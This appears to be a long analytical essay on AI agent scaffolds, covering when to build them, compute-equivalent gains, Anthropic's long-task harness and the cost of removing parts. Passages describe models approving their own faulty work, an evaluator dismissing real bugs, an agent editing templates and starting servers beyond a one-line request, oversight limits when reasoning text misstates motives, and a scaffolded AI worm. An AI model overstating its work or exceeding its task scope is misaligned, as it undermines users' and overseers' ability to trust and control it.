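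Cherny seems to make the same distinction in practice. Speaking to The Pragmatic Engineer, he recommended giving a model tools and programs to run without making it "a component of this larger system". Yet Anthropic has built a feature, called dynamic workflows, that coordinates very large numbers of agents. Cherny explains in an interview quoted in The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* that Claude starts one group of agents on a first pass and may then start another to check the results. One workflow rewrote Bun, the software that Claude Code runs on, in a different programming language in 11 days, using thousands of agents and some human steering.

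Cherny told Ramp that he thinks of dynamic workflows as a new form of test-time compute, one step beyond the model's highest thinking setting. People designed the sandbox, the budget and the ways of combining agents, while the model chooses the steps. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* predicts that elaborate arrangements of agents will disappear, but this doesn't conflict with dynamic workflows because the prediction is about arrangements that people drew up beforehand.

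Search needs a way to recognise success, which is unusually easy in chess and Go because their rules determine who has won. The Bun rewrite had a similar check in the large test suites of Bun and Node.js, an older program that does the same job. In Daring Fireball's *Boris Cherny on Trying to Get Claude Code to Rewrite the Claude* (2026), Cherny calls verification probably the most important thing that people get wrong.

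Cherny's own example shows how hard this can be. He asked Claude to rewrite Anthropic's desktop app in Swift, a programming language for Apple devices, and to compare the old and new versions pixel by pixel until it was done. First he had to connect a Mac for Claude to use and give it access to the code. A better model could not have done either for itself. After about two weeks, Claude was still running. Daring Fireball objected that the app's main problem was its design, so even a perfect copy would be a bad app. If that is right, copying the old app was the wrong target, even though it was precise and the agents had plenty of compute.

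Scaffolds that rely on extra compute can become obsolete too, as happened with the larger model in Gai and colleagues' experiments. Sutton's argument is only a reason to expect them to last longer than fixed workflows, because a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

### When the next model will catch up

Sutton says little about timing. He writes that massively more computation becomes available over a "slightly longer" time than a typical research project, but his examples took much longer. Go came two decades after chess, and the change in language processing took several decades. Someone who gave up on hand-built Go programs in 1997 and waited for search to work would have waited almost 20 years, while others had the best programs for most of that time.

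A scientist may care most about which method wins in the end, but a company has to pay its staff in the meantime. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and Sengottuvelu makes the same concession. Ramp tries to build for future models, but its product also has to work today, "because otherwise we won't have a business".

Today's models improve much faster than the computers in Sutton's examples did, so the wait may be months instead of decades. Even so, people close to the technology find it hard to predict how long a particular part will last. Cherny says that a year before his Y Combinator interview, he would have expected the terminal interface to last three months, but it was still in use. He was more accurate in May 2025, when he predicted that programmers would no longer need an IDE, the standard editor for writing code. He has since uninstalled his own.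 In the Y Combinator interview, he also thought that plan mode, which asks Claude to plan before it writes any code, might become unnecessary "in a month". He would lose little if he were wrong, since he wrote plan mode in 30 minutes and it adds only one sentence to the prompt. A start-up that leaves its product half-working for six months could lose much more.

Anthropic's staff also have better information than most of the people they advise. Wu told Willison that employees across the company often meet to discuss what the next generation of models should be able to do. An outside team has to guess from public releases, and the general trend may not predict whether the next model will fix the one failure the team cares about. The Econlib article describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which larger AI systems perform better on average but still fail unpredictably on particular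 tasks. A team could wait for a release that scores better on almost every benchmark and find that its agent still makes the same mistake.

Sutton's essay gives a reason to expect a high monthly loss of benefit, λ(1 − r), for scaffolds that encode human judgement, but it doesn't estimate the loss. A team that has kept its old test cases can estimate it roughly by running the last two or three models on them, with and without the scaffold, and measuring how quickly the difference has shrunk.

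## The case for building on current models now

People who want to build now usually accept that better models are coming. They argue that improving an existing model is cheap, that a team gives up useful work while it waits, and that current models can do more than anyone has got out of them. Some add that an agent is safer when much of its ability comes from the scaffold. The first two arguments matter to a single company, but the other two concern the field as a whole, so a company could accept them and still decide to wait.

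### Cheap improvements and expensive training

A ten-point gain on a maths test may represent a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement. Their term "post-training enhancements" is broader than "post-training" because it covers prompts and scaffolds as well as further training.

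To estimate the gain from an enhancement, Davidson and colleagues take the score of an enhanced model trained with compute C and work out how much training compute, C′, a plain model would need to reach that score. The gain is C′/C. They ran no experiments and relied on published scores, so they could often give only a lower limit. For example, if a small model with an enhancement beats a plain model trained with 20 times as much compute, the gain is more than 20.

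In one case, researchers gave maths word problems to two versions of GPT-3, one with 175 billion weights and one with between 6 and 7 billion. For the small version, they also trained a verifier, a copy of the model that learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The small model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. This system outscored the large model, which had no verifier. Both versions had been trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the large one had used about 26 times as much. Adding the verifier therefore improved the small model's score by more than increasing its training compute about 26 times would have.

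Training the verifier took very little compute. It was trained on 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens per solution. This comes to 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of what the model had already been trained on. Running it took much more, because each question needed 100 solutions and 100 ratings, about 200 times the compute of a single answer. Even with a model a 26th of the size, this is nearly eight times the compute of one answer from the large model. By a rough calculation from these figures, the small model with its verifier uses less total compute than the large model, including training, for up to around 650 million questions.

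The table gives one example of each of the five kinds of enhancement.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on factual and maths questions | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Worked examples that lead the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
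| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | 80 times |
| Choosing a solution | The verifier | over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Orca, a small model that learned from a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the one-time compute they required was typically less than 1% of that used in the original training. The survey left out human labour, which can cost more than the compute. For a later verifier, people had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take more than 1,000 hours at five seconds a label.

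The figures are also least informative about scaffolds. LATS was the only scaffold for which Davidson and colleagues could estimate a gain. Many agents do things that a bare model can't, such as running a chemistry experiment, so no amount of training compute gives the same result. An estimate can also be very high because more training barely helps on that test. Toolformer's gain ranged from more than 20 on some benchmarks to nothing on translation, even though it had a translation tool. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method does well.

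All these estimates date from 2023, before the first reasoning models, and training has changed a lot since. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then found ways to train models to reason at length, and post-training grew so quickly that GPT-5 probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5.

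Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models at roughly 10x, with a plausible range from 1x to 100x. For Anthropic's models, about half the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. A team that had waited for the new models got this improvement without doing any work of its own.

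*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) summarises the objection as "post-training ate the harness". It hypothesises that developers now train models to do what scaffolds once did, such as searching for the next thing to try, recovering from a failed step and deciding when to stop. The advantage that a specialised scaffold has over a basic coding agent with a weaker model then tends to disappear with a stronger one. However, training may not replace everything a scaffold does, since the models that Gai and colleagues trained to replace one performed worse than a scaffolded model of the same size.

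Scaffold work has remained cheap. *Harness-S* (2026) reports that one existing method of automatically searching for better scaffolds used about 35 hours on a graphics processor and 4.9 million tokens from a commercial model. The test used a model with four billion weights and a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. At current rental prices, the search probably cost a few hundred dollars at most. Developing a new model costs more than its final training run alone. Epoch AI examined three companies and found that final runs were a small share of each one's spending on research and development compute.

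But the developer of a model pays for its training, not the companies that use it, and recovers the money from millions of customers. A team with $100,000 to spend can't fund a training run, so its choice is between a scaffold and a new model that it will be able to rent in a few months anyway. The comparison with training costs is a good reason for a developer, or a public funder, to move some money from training to scaffolds. For everyone else, a scaffold is worth building if it earns back its cost before the next model arrives.

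### What a team gains in the meantime

A team that waits forgoes the test cases and knowledge of the task it would have gained by building, as well as the monthly benefit. Suppose an insurer builds an agent to process claims and discovers that most of the agent's errors come from scanned letters that contradict the form. The insurer can keep those claims, with the correct decisions, as a test for every later model. It will also know that an agent needs access to the letters, however capable the model is.

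The insurer could do much of this without a scaffold, by collecting old claims, writing down the correct decisions and trying each new model on them with a simple loop. That is a good plan for a team that expects its failure to disappear soon. However, if an agent gets stuck at the first step, the team learns nothing about the fifth. A scaffold that gets a weak model through the early steps lets the team find the later problems before a stronger model reaches them unaided. Some of what the team learns will still be useless after the switch, especially wording tricks that suited only the old model.

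The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel goes further and doubts that some tasks need a better model. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) uses an example from *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026). Willison had noticed an unwanted scroll bar in a web application. He gave a screenshot and a one-line request to Claude Fable 5, released two days earlier, and left the computer.

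Fable wrote test pages to reproduce the fault and opened them in several browsers. It worked out how to take a screenshot of a single browser window, and edited the application's templates so that the faulty dialog would open by itself. It also wrote a small web server to collect measurements from the page. The fix was two lines of CSS, the language that controls how a web page looks. At full price, the session would have cost about $12.

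Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, because it would not have had to build a debugging system first. Raffel suspects that in cases like this, the extra capability mainly lets the user be lazy. Raffel also cites reports that recent open-weight models run on ordinary consumer hardware and, "when harnessed correctly", come close to the best closed models of late 2025 as coding agents.

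Nobody has tested Raffel's claim about the scroll bar, but part of the session resembles a test. Before Fable had finished, some guardrail that Willison couldn't see switched the session to Opus, a weaker model. Opus went on using Fable's tricks and soon found and checked the fix, so it could use the tools once they existed. But Opus also had the full transcript, including everything Fable had learned about the fault, which it would not have had in a fresh session with the same tools.

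Paying for a stronger model instead of building tools can also be good value. Suppose an engineer needs two hours, at $100 an hour, to set up browser tools that let a cheaper model fix each fault for $2 instead of the $12 it costs with Fable. The tools pay for themselves after 20 faults, so a company that gets several a week should build them, but someone who gets two a year should pay for Fable. Willison's session suggests a cheaper way to get the tools. Fable had in effect built them during the session, and afterwards he asked Opus, a weaker model, to write up all the tricks with working code. If a team can reuse such a document, its building cost is close to the $12 it has already spent.

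### Ability that nobody has drawn out yet

Some people who worry about AI risk argue that the whole field moves on from its models too early. They believe existing models have a large *capability overhang*, meaning ability that nobody has yet drawn out.

People discovered most of what GPT-3 could do over several years after its release, as they wrote better prompts and scaffolds and studied the model's internals. Proponents of building on current models infer that today's best models must also have a lot of undiscovered ability. A developer has to divide its effort between studying its current model and building the next one, and competition pushes it towards the next one. If developers started a new model only when they were confident that they had got everything out of the old one, this overhang of undiscovered ability would be much smaller.

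The third step is that this is dangerous. Many safety policies set a red line, a level of ability at which a developer must stop or add protections, and depend on tests to show when a model reaches it. If the tests find only part of what a model can do, the model may be far past the line by the time they show it has crossed. Finally, people find it hard to reason about abilities they haven't seen and tend to assume there are none. If the argument is right, developers and governments will therefore underestimate the overhang.

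Only the first two steps are relevant to whether to build. Many people who accept all four would rather slow AI down than write more scaffolds, because they expect that anything that brings out a model's hidden abilities will make AI more powerful.

Critics of the argument ask for an example of a useful task that a current model could do with better scaffolding but that nobody has yet got it to do. They exclude tasks that need an enormous amount of compute per answer. Defenders have replied with methods, including better prompts, fine-tuning, scaffolds and sampling, instead of naming a task. In the critics' experience, models fail because they don't think well enough, for instance when fixing a difficult bug or following unfamiliar logic in a large program. A scaffold that gets round such a failure often works because a person has put the missing thought into the instructions.

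Defenders reply that being unable to name a task proves little against an overhang. They argue that in three years people will know much more about what today's models can do, just as they now know more about the models of three years ago. Someone who had tried hard to improve a model and failed would have real evidence against an overhang.

This answer is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but it would apply equally well to a model with nothing left to find. It also assumes that discovery will continue at the pace of the GPT-3 years, when people were new to language models and the easy discoveries had not yet been made. One critic proposed a better question: could the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago match today's with enough effort? In one small example where the answer was yes, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with only a simple prompt on a programming benchmark. But LATS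 used about 80 times as much compute, the kind of increase the critics exclude, and programming tasks come with tests that help the search.

OpenAI's models provide a larger example. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. Much improvement was evidently possible without a new base model. But this was heavy training that changed the weights, and some of the ability may have been new rather than hidden. No outside team could have achieved the same gains with a scaffold. To customers, each release was the next model, so this history supports both the belief in an overhang and the advice to wait.

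Models are more likely to have untapped ability in work that developers haven't trained them for so intensively. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop, the company attributed many of the model's mistakes to a lack of scaffolding, such as careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools. Running a shop is at least a specific candidate for the task the critics asked for, though Anthropic had not yet shown the improvement it predicted. Some researchers think the overhang has stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because developers now do so much of this work themselves.

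### Readable scaffolds and sudden jumps

The safety argument for scaffolds compares a very strong model that does almost everything in a single call with an equally capable agent built from a weaker model and a scaffold that divides the work into steps. In the scaffolded agent, the goal, the plan and the messages between steps are ordinary text, and each step does a job that a person can understand. An overseer can read the plan, change a goal or block an action. Supporters also expect that the weaker model is less likely to be able to hide its aims.

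They add that improving scaffolds early prevents a sudden jump in ability later. If developers spend billions on models and only millions on scaffolds, a small investment in scaffolds could make every existing agent more capable at once. That might happen just when models have become powerful enough to make it dangerous, or after a pause in training. Finding the improvements now would spread them out and give people time to adapt.

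In 2023 one supporter put rough numbers on this trade-off. If better scaffolds bring AI forward by a day now, they might slow later progress by half a day, because some of the easy improvements will already have been made. A day later on, when AI is powerful and people are working harder on its risks, may be worth at least two days now, so the gain and loss would roughly cancel out. The supporter thought any estimate of the later slowdown from 0 to 0.9 days was defensible. At 0.9 days scaffold work would clearly be worthwhile, but at 0 it would only speed AI up, so the calculation does little to settle the question.

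Early work also may not use up the gains from scaffolding. Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, and that some enhancements work only above a certain model size. Each new model may therefore allow new scaffold improvements, including some that nobody could have found with the old one.

The claim about readability was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Scaffolds at the time, such as AutoGPT, wrote out their subgoals in full, but they did not work very well. Critics predicted, largely correctly, that developers would instead train agents end to end and that the models would do more of the planning themselves. In a minimal scaffold, the main record of an agent's plan is the model's own reasoning text, which may omit or misstate what drives its actions. Automatic scaffold search could weaken the argument further, because it selects scaffolds by score,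 whether or not people can understand them.

Even a complete record helps only if somebody reads it. Willison's session produced nearly 69,000 tokens of output. He saw Fable open a browser by itself, couldn't tell at first how it was doing so, and relied on Opus's report to reconstruct what had happened. A scaffold with a fixed list of browser tools would have been easier to supervise, because it could have asked for permission before the model edited a template or started a server. That is a good argument for permission controls however capable the model is, but it doesn't show that planners or groups of subagents make an agent safer.

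The most serious reply to the safety argument is that finding improvements also spreads them. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but almost anyone can copy a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues warn that rules on large training runs would miss this kind of progress. Raffel mentions a recently developed AI worm, a program that spreads between computers. It apparently combines a mediocre local model with a sophisticated scaffold. If that description is right, much of the danger came from the scaffold. The worm's developers withheld the model's name for security reasons, but the makers of a model with public weights can't recall it after somebody finds a better way to use it.

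Safety testers face the same difficulty. They may declare a dangerous model safe if they use weak scaffolds, but publishing strong ones helps everyone who wants a more capable agent. They can avoid part of this problem by publishing the model's results and withholding the scaffold. A company that sells agents, however, has to put its best scaffold into the product, where competitors can study how it behaves.

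## The case for scaffolds built to be removed

Some engineers expect the next model to make much of their scaffold unnecessary, but they build it anyway and make it easy to take apart. They treat each part as a guess about what the current model can't do, and they retest each guess when a new model comes out. They therefore accept a low retention fraction, r, for many parts.

Martin (2025) takes the idea from a talk by Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI. Chung advised researchers to add the structure needed for the available compute and data, and to remove it later because it will hold back further improvement. Removing all of it can be difficult. Martin's own research agent still had its parallel writers after a redesign. After Martin removed them, the agent scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, which put it in the top ten. Martin now recommends avoiding frameworks whose abstractions make parts hard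 to remove.

If a team follows Cherny's advice to build for the model of six months from now, its product works badly in the meantime. A removable scaffold can make the product work today, but it has to take little work to build. Burleigh (2026) spent months on a rigid pipeline for research reports, then rebuilt it over a weekend as four command-line tools and a few prompts for Claude Code, and the new version performed just as well.

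### Anthropic's scaffold for long programming tasks

In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran describes a scaffold that builds a complete web application from a request of one to four sentences. Each of its three agents addresses a failure he had seen in earlier runs.

A planner expands the request into a full product specification. Its instructions are to be ambitious about features but leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would affect everything built on it. A generator then writes the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. After each sprint, an evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it on several criteria. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

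The evaluator is a separate agent because models tend to praise their own work, even when a person can see it is mediocre. A separate evaluator is also too lenient at first, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make an evaluator strict than to make a generator critical of its own work.

Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, the evaluator reviews the proposal, and they exchange files until they agree on what "done" means. This turns a deliberately general specification into testable criteria. One sprint, for the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. One required that dragging the mouse with the rectangle tool fill an area with tiles, and the evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only where the drag began and ended.

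The game-making program was Rajasekaran's main test. The request was for a tool for making two-dimensional retro games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the result. A single agent running on Opus 4.5 finished in 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible, but the characters didn't respond to any input because the code connecting them to the game was faulty. The full scaffold, with the same model, took six hours and cost $200. Its planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints. Rajasekaran could play the resulting game, although the physics was rough and one wall was too high to jump over.

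The scaffold cost over 20 times more than the single agent, but only its game worked, so the extra money was well spent for anyone who needs the program. The result is limited evidence about scaffolds, because Rajasekaran ran each version once on this task and judged the results personally. The post doesn't report what the single agent could have done with the same $200, which would have covered 22 attempts, or further repairs to the first one with an instruction to play the game before stopping. The $200 also leaves out the engineer's time. Rajasekaran had to read the logs and rewrite the evaluator's instructions over several rounds, because early versions found real bugs, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work.

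### What each new model made unnecessary

An earlier version of the scaffold was built for Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while Rajasekaran was simplifying the newer version. The table shows the scaffold's parts across the three models.

| Part | Weakness it assumes | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | The model stops early as its context window fills | Needed | Dropped | Not used |
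| Sprints | The model loses track of a long build | One feature at a time | One feature at a time | Dropped |
| Planner | The model starts without a plan and attempts too little | None; the user wrote the specification | Added | Kept |
| Evaluator | The model approves its own faulty work | None | Graded every sprint | Graded the whole build |

A context reset starts a fresh agent with a written handover. Compaction alone had not stopped Sonnet 4.5 from finishing too early, so the team accepted the extra code, tokens and delay that resets required. Rajasekaran dropped the resets with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's staff don't quite agree on when the models stopped finishing too early. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, describe the same line of work but say Opus 4.5 still did this and Opus 4.6 did not. A team deciding whether to drop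 resets should therefore test them on its own tasks.

Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the scaffold by cutting many parts at once and adding some new ideas. The results got worse, and it was unclear which missing part had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time and compared the results. Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. Without the planner, the generator began coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features, so Rajasekaran kept the planner.

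The case for removing the evaluator was less clear. The applications had been close to the limit of what Opus 4.5 could build alone, and the evaluator caught important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do much of the same work reliably, so checking that part was unnecessary, but the evaluator still helped with the hardest features.

Rajasekaran tested the simplified scaffold by asking for a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70. The evaluator reported that users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button didn't record anything. Its three passes cost only $10.39, but the two rounds of building that followed its reports cost another $42.77. Together they made up 43% of the bill, so most of the expense of using an evaluator comes from the extra building its reports lead to.

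The evaluator is worth this only if the generator fails often enough. Suppose checking a feature costs $3, and a fault costs $60 more to fix once a user has found it. The check pays for itself if it catches a fault in more than one feature in 20. If a new model lowers the fault rate from one in five to one in 50, the check is no longer worthwhile for those features. But the team may use the new model to attempt harder features. If it again fails on one in five of them, the check is worth as much as before. The evaluator's r is therefore close to zero for a team whose work stays the same and close to one for a team that always works at the limit of its model.

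In a more recent example, Anthropic cut Claude Code's standing instructions by 80%. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations for Opus 5 and Fable 5. The old instructions told the model to write almost no comments in code because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. This rule was wrong for users who wanted comments, and it could contradict their own instructions, leaving the model to reconcile the two. The new instructions tell the model to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented.

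### Parts that gain from a better model

Some scaffold parts become more useful as the model improves. In Anthropic's compaction test on BrowseComp, r seems to be above 1, because a larger budget didn't help Sonnet 4.5 but helped Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 considerably. The exact value of r is unknown because Anthropic doesn't give scores for the same models without compaction.

Anthropic saw a similar change when it gave its models a folder for notes while they played Pokémon, a long adventure game. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town. Its folder held 31 files, including two with nearly the same facts about caterpillar-like creatures. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three of the badges that mark progress through the game. It had ten files, sorted into folders, and one listed lessons from its own failures. Opus 4.6 was also a better player, but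 a notes folder helps more when the model writes useful notes.

Engineers can also replace a fixed rule with a more general tool. A simple scaffold puts every tool result into the prompt, so a model that needs one column of a large table has to read the entire table. An engineer could write a filter, but would have to guess which data will matter. Anthropic instead let Opus 4.6 write code that calls the tools and filters the results before they reach the prompt. Its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. This gain came from changing the scaffold, which still had to provide a place to run the code but left more of the decisions to the model.

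### Which parts last

Workarounds for a model's weaknesses, such as context resets, sprints and repeated instructions, are the first parts of a scaffold to disappear. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) finds the same in software for mathematicians, where detailed step-by-step instructions and retrieval tricks tend to become unnecessary. It predicts that parts that manage context or separate roles will depend less on the model's strength. Anthropic's experience supports this for separate roles, since the company kept the planner and evaluator, but not for context management, since it removed the resets first.

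General tools last longer because a better model can do more with the same tool. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time, using only a command line and a text editor. Claude Code still relies on both. Yichao Ji, co-founder of the general-purpose agent Manus, says in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus* that Manus gives its model only 10 to 20 basic functions. The model does everything else by running programs on a virtual computer.

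Tests, permissions, records and links to outside systems should last longest, since most of them don't compensate for a weakness in the model. Komesarook (2026), in *To Scaffold or Not to Scaffold*, imagines a model with unlimited context and near-perfect reasoning. It could check a financial statement of several thousand pages in one pass, without the software that now divides up the job. But it could not work out how a negotiation will end or which of two web pages customers will prefer, because that information doesn't exist yet. Some software would still have to send the offer, wait for the reply and keep track of what has changed. Regulators will also want an audit trail, even from a very capable model. Komesarook writes for Laminar, which sells software for monitoring agents and so benefits if people accept this argument, but the examples are sound.

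Anthropic built its hosted agent service around a similar division. The company's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes three separate pieces: a log of everything that happens in a session, the loop that calls the model, and a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run code. If the loop crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. Anthropic can also replace the loop without changing the log or the sandbox. It expects its current loops to become obsolete and designed the connections between the pieces to outlast them.

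The service keeps passwords and access keys where code in the sandbox can't reach them. Anthropic could have left them within reach and limited what each key allows, but it points out that this would be another guess about what Claude can't do with a limited key. A security measure that depends on the model's weakness has to be retested at every release, and its failure could do far more harm than keeping an unnecessary planner.

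The histories of two open-source scaffolds fit this sorting fairly well. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, 2026) examines their code and change history. LangChain's Deep Agents began with many built-in parts but has since dropped its standing prompt and made its planning list an option for one model. Pi began with four tools and a prompt of about 300 tokens, and has gained a permanent session record and crash recovery. But it has also gained compaction, which its makers had once rejected, and a long catalogue of model quirks with about 15 compatibility settings for a single message format. These are workarounds, so even Pi's makers, who are committed to minimalism, found some worth having. Dai treats the histories as suggestive, not as a controlled study.

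Even when a need lasts, the scaffold that meets it can change. Anthropic used to rely on dedicated tools to control risky actions. Claude Code now has a mode in which a second Claude judges whether each command is safe, which reduces the need for such tools. The permission check remains, but a model now does part of it.

### Checks that outlast the scaffold

A team can safely remove a part only if it can tell whether the result still works. Sul and Ré reached this conclusion in *Retire the Abstractions* from their work at Hazy Research, a Stanford group that writes very fast programs for graphics chips. In 2025 the group wrote a megakernel, a single large program that does work normally split among many small ones. Coordinating this work was too complicated to keep in mind, so they first built a layer of code to simplify it. They still spent a couple of months on faults such as deadlocks,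 in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. In 2026 they wrote another megakernel without the layer, because AI agents could turn rough instructions into detailed code.

The layer had helped human programmers rather than a model, so it wasn't a scaffold in the usual sense, but the way the group replaced it is still instructive. The group kept its reference implementations, its limits on numerical error and its knowledge of what a chart of the program's timing should look like as checks. Sul and Ré call a reliable check an oracle, and write that they can "only retire a layer once we have an oracle that outlives it". They would keep the scaffolding where nobody knows what a correct result looks like.

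Anthropic's music program had no such check for how good the music sounded. The evaluator could confirm that a button worked, but Claude can't hear. Prabaker and Wilson judged the program well developed but its music poor. If Rajasekaran had removed a part of the scaffold that improved the music, no automated test would have detected the loss.

Sul and Ré also describe a drawback of removing shared code. When ten teams use one library, they all test the same code, which makes it more reliable over time. If each team generates its own program instead, there are ten separate sets of bugs. Sul and Ré add that their experience is a single, biased sample, since they removed a layer in a field they know very well.

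### The cost of testing and removing parts

The main objection is that all this testing takes a lot of work and never ends. *RRSI* (2026) observes that the best scaffold is tied to one model, so engineers have to repeat the work at every release. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that a difference between scaffolds on one model does not carry over to another, so results from an old model don't save much work.

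Testing the removal of four parts, with five runs for each and five of the complete scaffold, would take 25 runs. At $125 a run, based on Rajasekaran's costs, that is about $3,100 for each new model, and five runs would reveal only large differences. Someone would also have to judge the 25 applications. Prabaker and Wilson say that their evaluator's scores are not very comparable across products and runs, and that their team still prefers to read an agent's full record by hand when something goes wrong.

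Even careful testing can miss a drop in performance. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time. One test showed that the new line had lowered performance by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20 and now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to these instructions, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This broader testing makes its later finding of "no measurable loss" from the 80% cut more credible, but performance could still have dropped on tasks outside the test set.

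Removing one part at a time can mislead a team when two parts do the same job, because taking out either one makes no difference and the team might conclude that it needs neither. Parts can also depend on each other, as in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), where a ledger brought no measurable gain until the scaffold also had a file of lessons from earlier runs. A team can guard against both mistakes by testing the final, reduced scaffold against the original.

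Most teams can't afford to test everything at each release. Suppose a part costs $1,000 a month to run, testing whether it still helps costs $5,000, and there is a 50% chance that it no longer does. On average, the test saves money only if the team would otherwise have kept the part for more than ten months. The team might do better to test only its most expensive parts.

An unnecessary part may also make the agent worse, but that calculation counts only the tokens it uses. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found that a model with unchanged weights could do worse on earlier tasks because its scaffold had grown. The loss was at most about 5% when the additions were tools or skills, but up to 34.7% when they were other agents. At Manus, about a third of the actions in some early tasks went into updating a to-do list. The company rebuilt its agent five times between March and October 2025, and Ji attributes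 its biggest improvements to removing things, but gives no figures.

Manus also tests its scaffold without waiting for a new release, by keeping the scaffold fixed and swapping a weaker model for a stronger one. If performance rises a lot, Ji considers the design more likely to last, since next year's cheap model may be as good as today's best. The swap can expose a scaffold that holds a strong model back, but a scaffold that does nothing would also pass. To find out whether the scaffold still helps, the team also has to run both models without it. If the scaffold adds 15 points to the weaker model and 6 to the stronger one, r is about 0.4, and the team can plan the next removal before the new model arrives.

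## How much performance depends on the scaffold

In the investment calculation, a scaffold's monthly benefit depends on how much better an agent does with it than with what the team would otherwise use. Researchers measure this by running one model on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds. The gaps they found range from zero to almost 50 percentage points, mainly because they compared very different things. The largest gaps appear when one scaffold suits the job badly or has a fault. Scaffolds that work properly usually score within a few points of each other, though they can differ a lot in cost.

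### The largest gaps

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the most striking results. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in one scaffold and 34% in another. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and the score of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, fell by nearly 48 percentage points. The figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which a Princeton-based group runs to test many models and scaffolds in the same way.

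This position paper argues that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks, so its authors had a reason to look for large gaps. In all three cases the better scaffold was SWE-agent, which has its own commands for editing code. The other was the leaderboard's generalist scaffold, which uses the same tools and prompts for repairing software, serving airline customers and reproducing research papers.

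Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built the generalist scaffold in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* to find out what a scaffold gives up by working across several benchmarks. It scored lower than SWE-agent in 11 of 12 comparisons on the repair tasks, and lower than a specialised scaffold in 9 of 12 on reproducing research papers, but it was cheaper in 20 of the 24. The 34-point gap for Sonnet 4.5 therefore shows how much a team can lose by using an unsuitable scaffold, but it doesn't show that more work on a suitable one would bring a similar gain. With only 50 tasks, the gap could also be off by about 18 points either way.

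Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three versions of a scaffold on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Replacing the barest version with the fullest raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each and that of GLM-5.1 by 13. When all three models used the same version, the best scored only 2.5 to 5 points higher than the worst.

Two design choices made this outcome likely. The experimenters picked models that were close together on a public leaderboard, so switching models was unlikely to change the score much. They also left basic parts out of the barest version of the scaffold, which did not retry after a failed tool call or shorten a long history. GPT-5.4 scored 55% with that version, whereas older models reached up to 74% with Lieret and colleagues' short loop. The 100 tasks may have been harder than average, and the agents had only 50 steps, but the barest version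 still looks worse than a good minimal scaffold.

### Comparisons that find little or nothing

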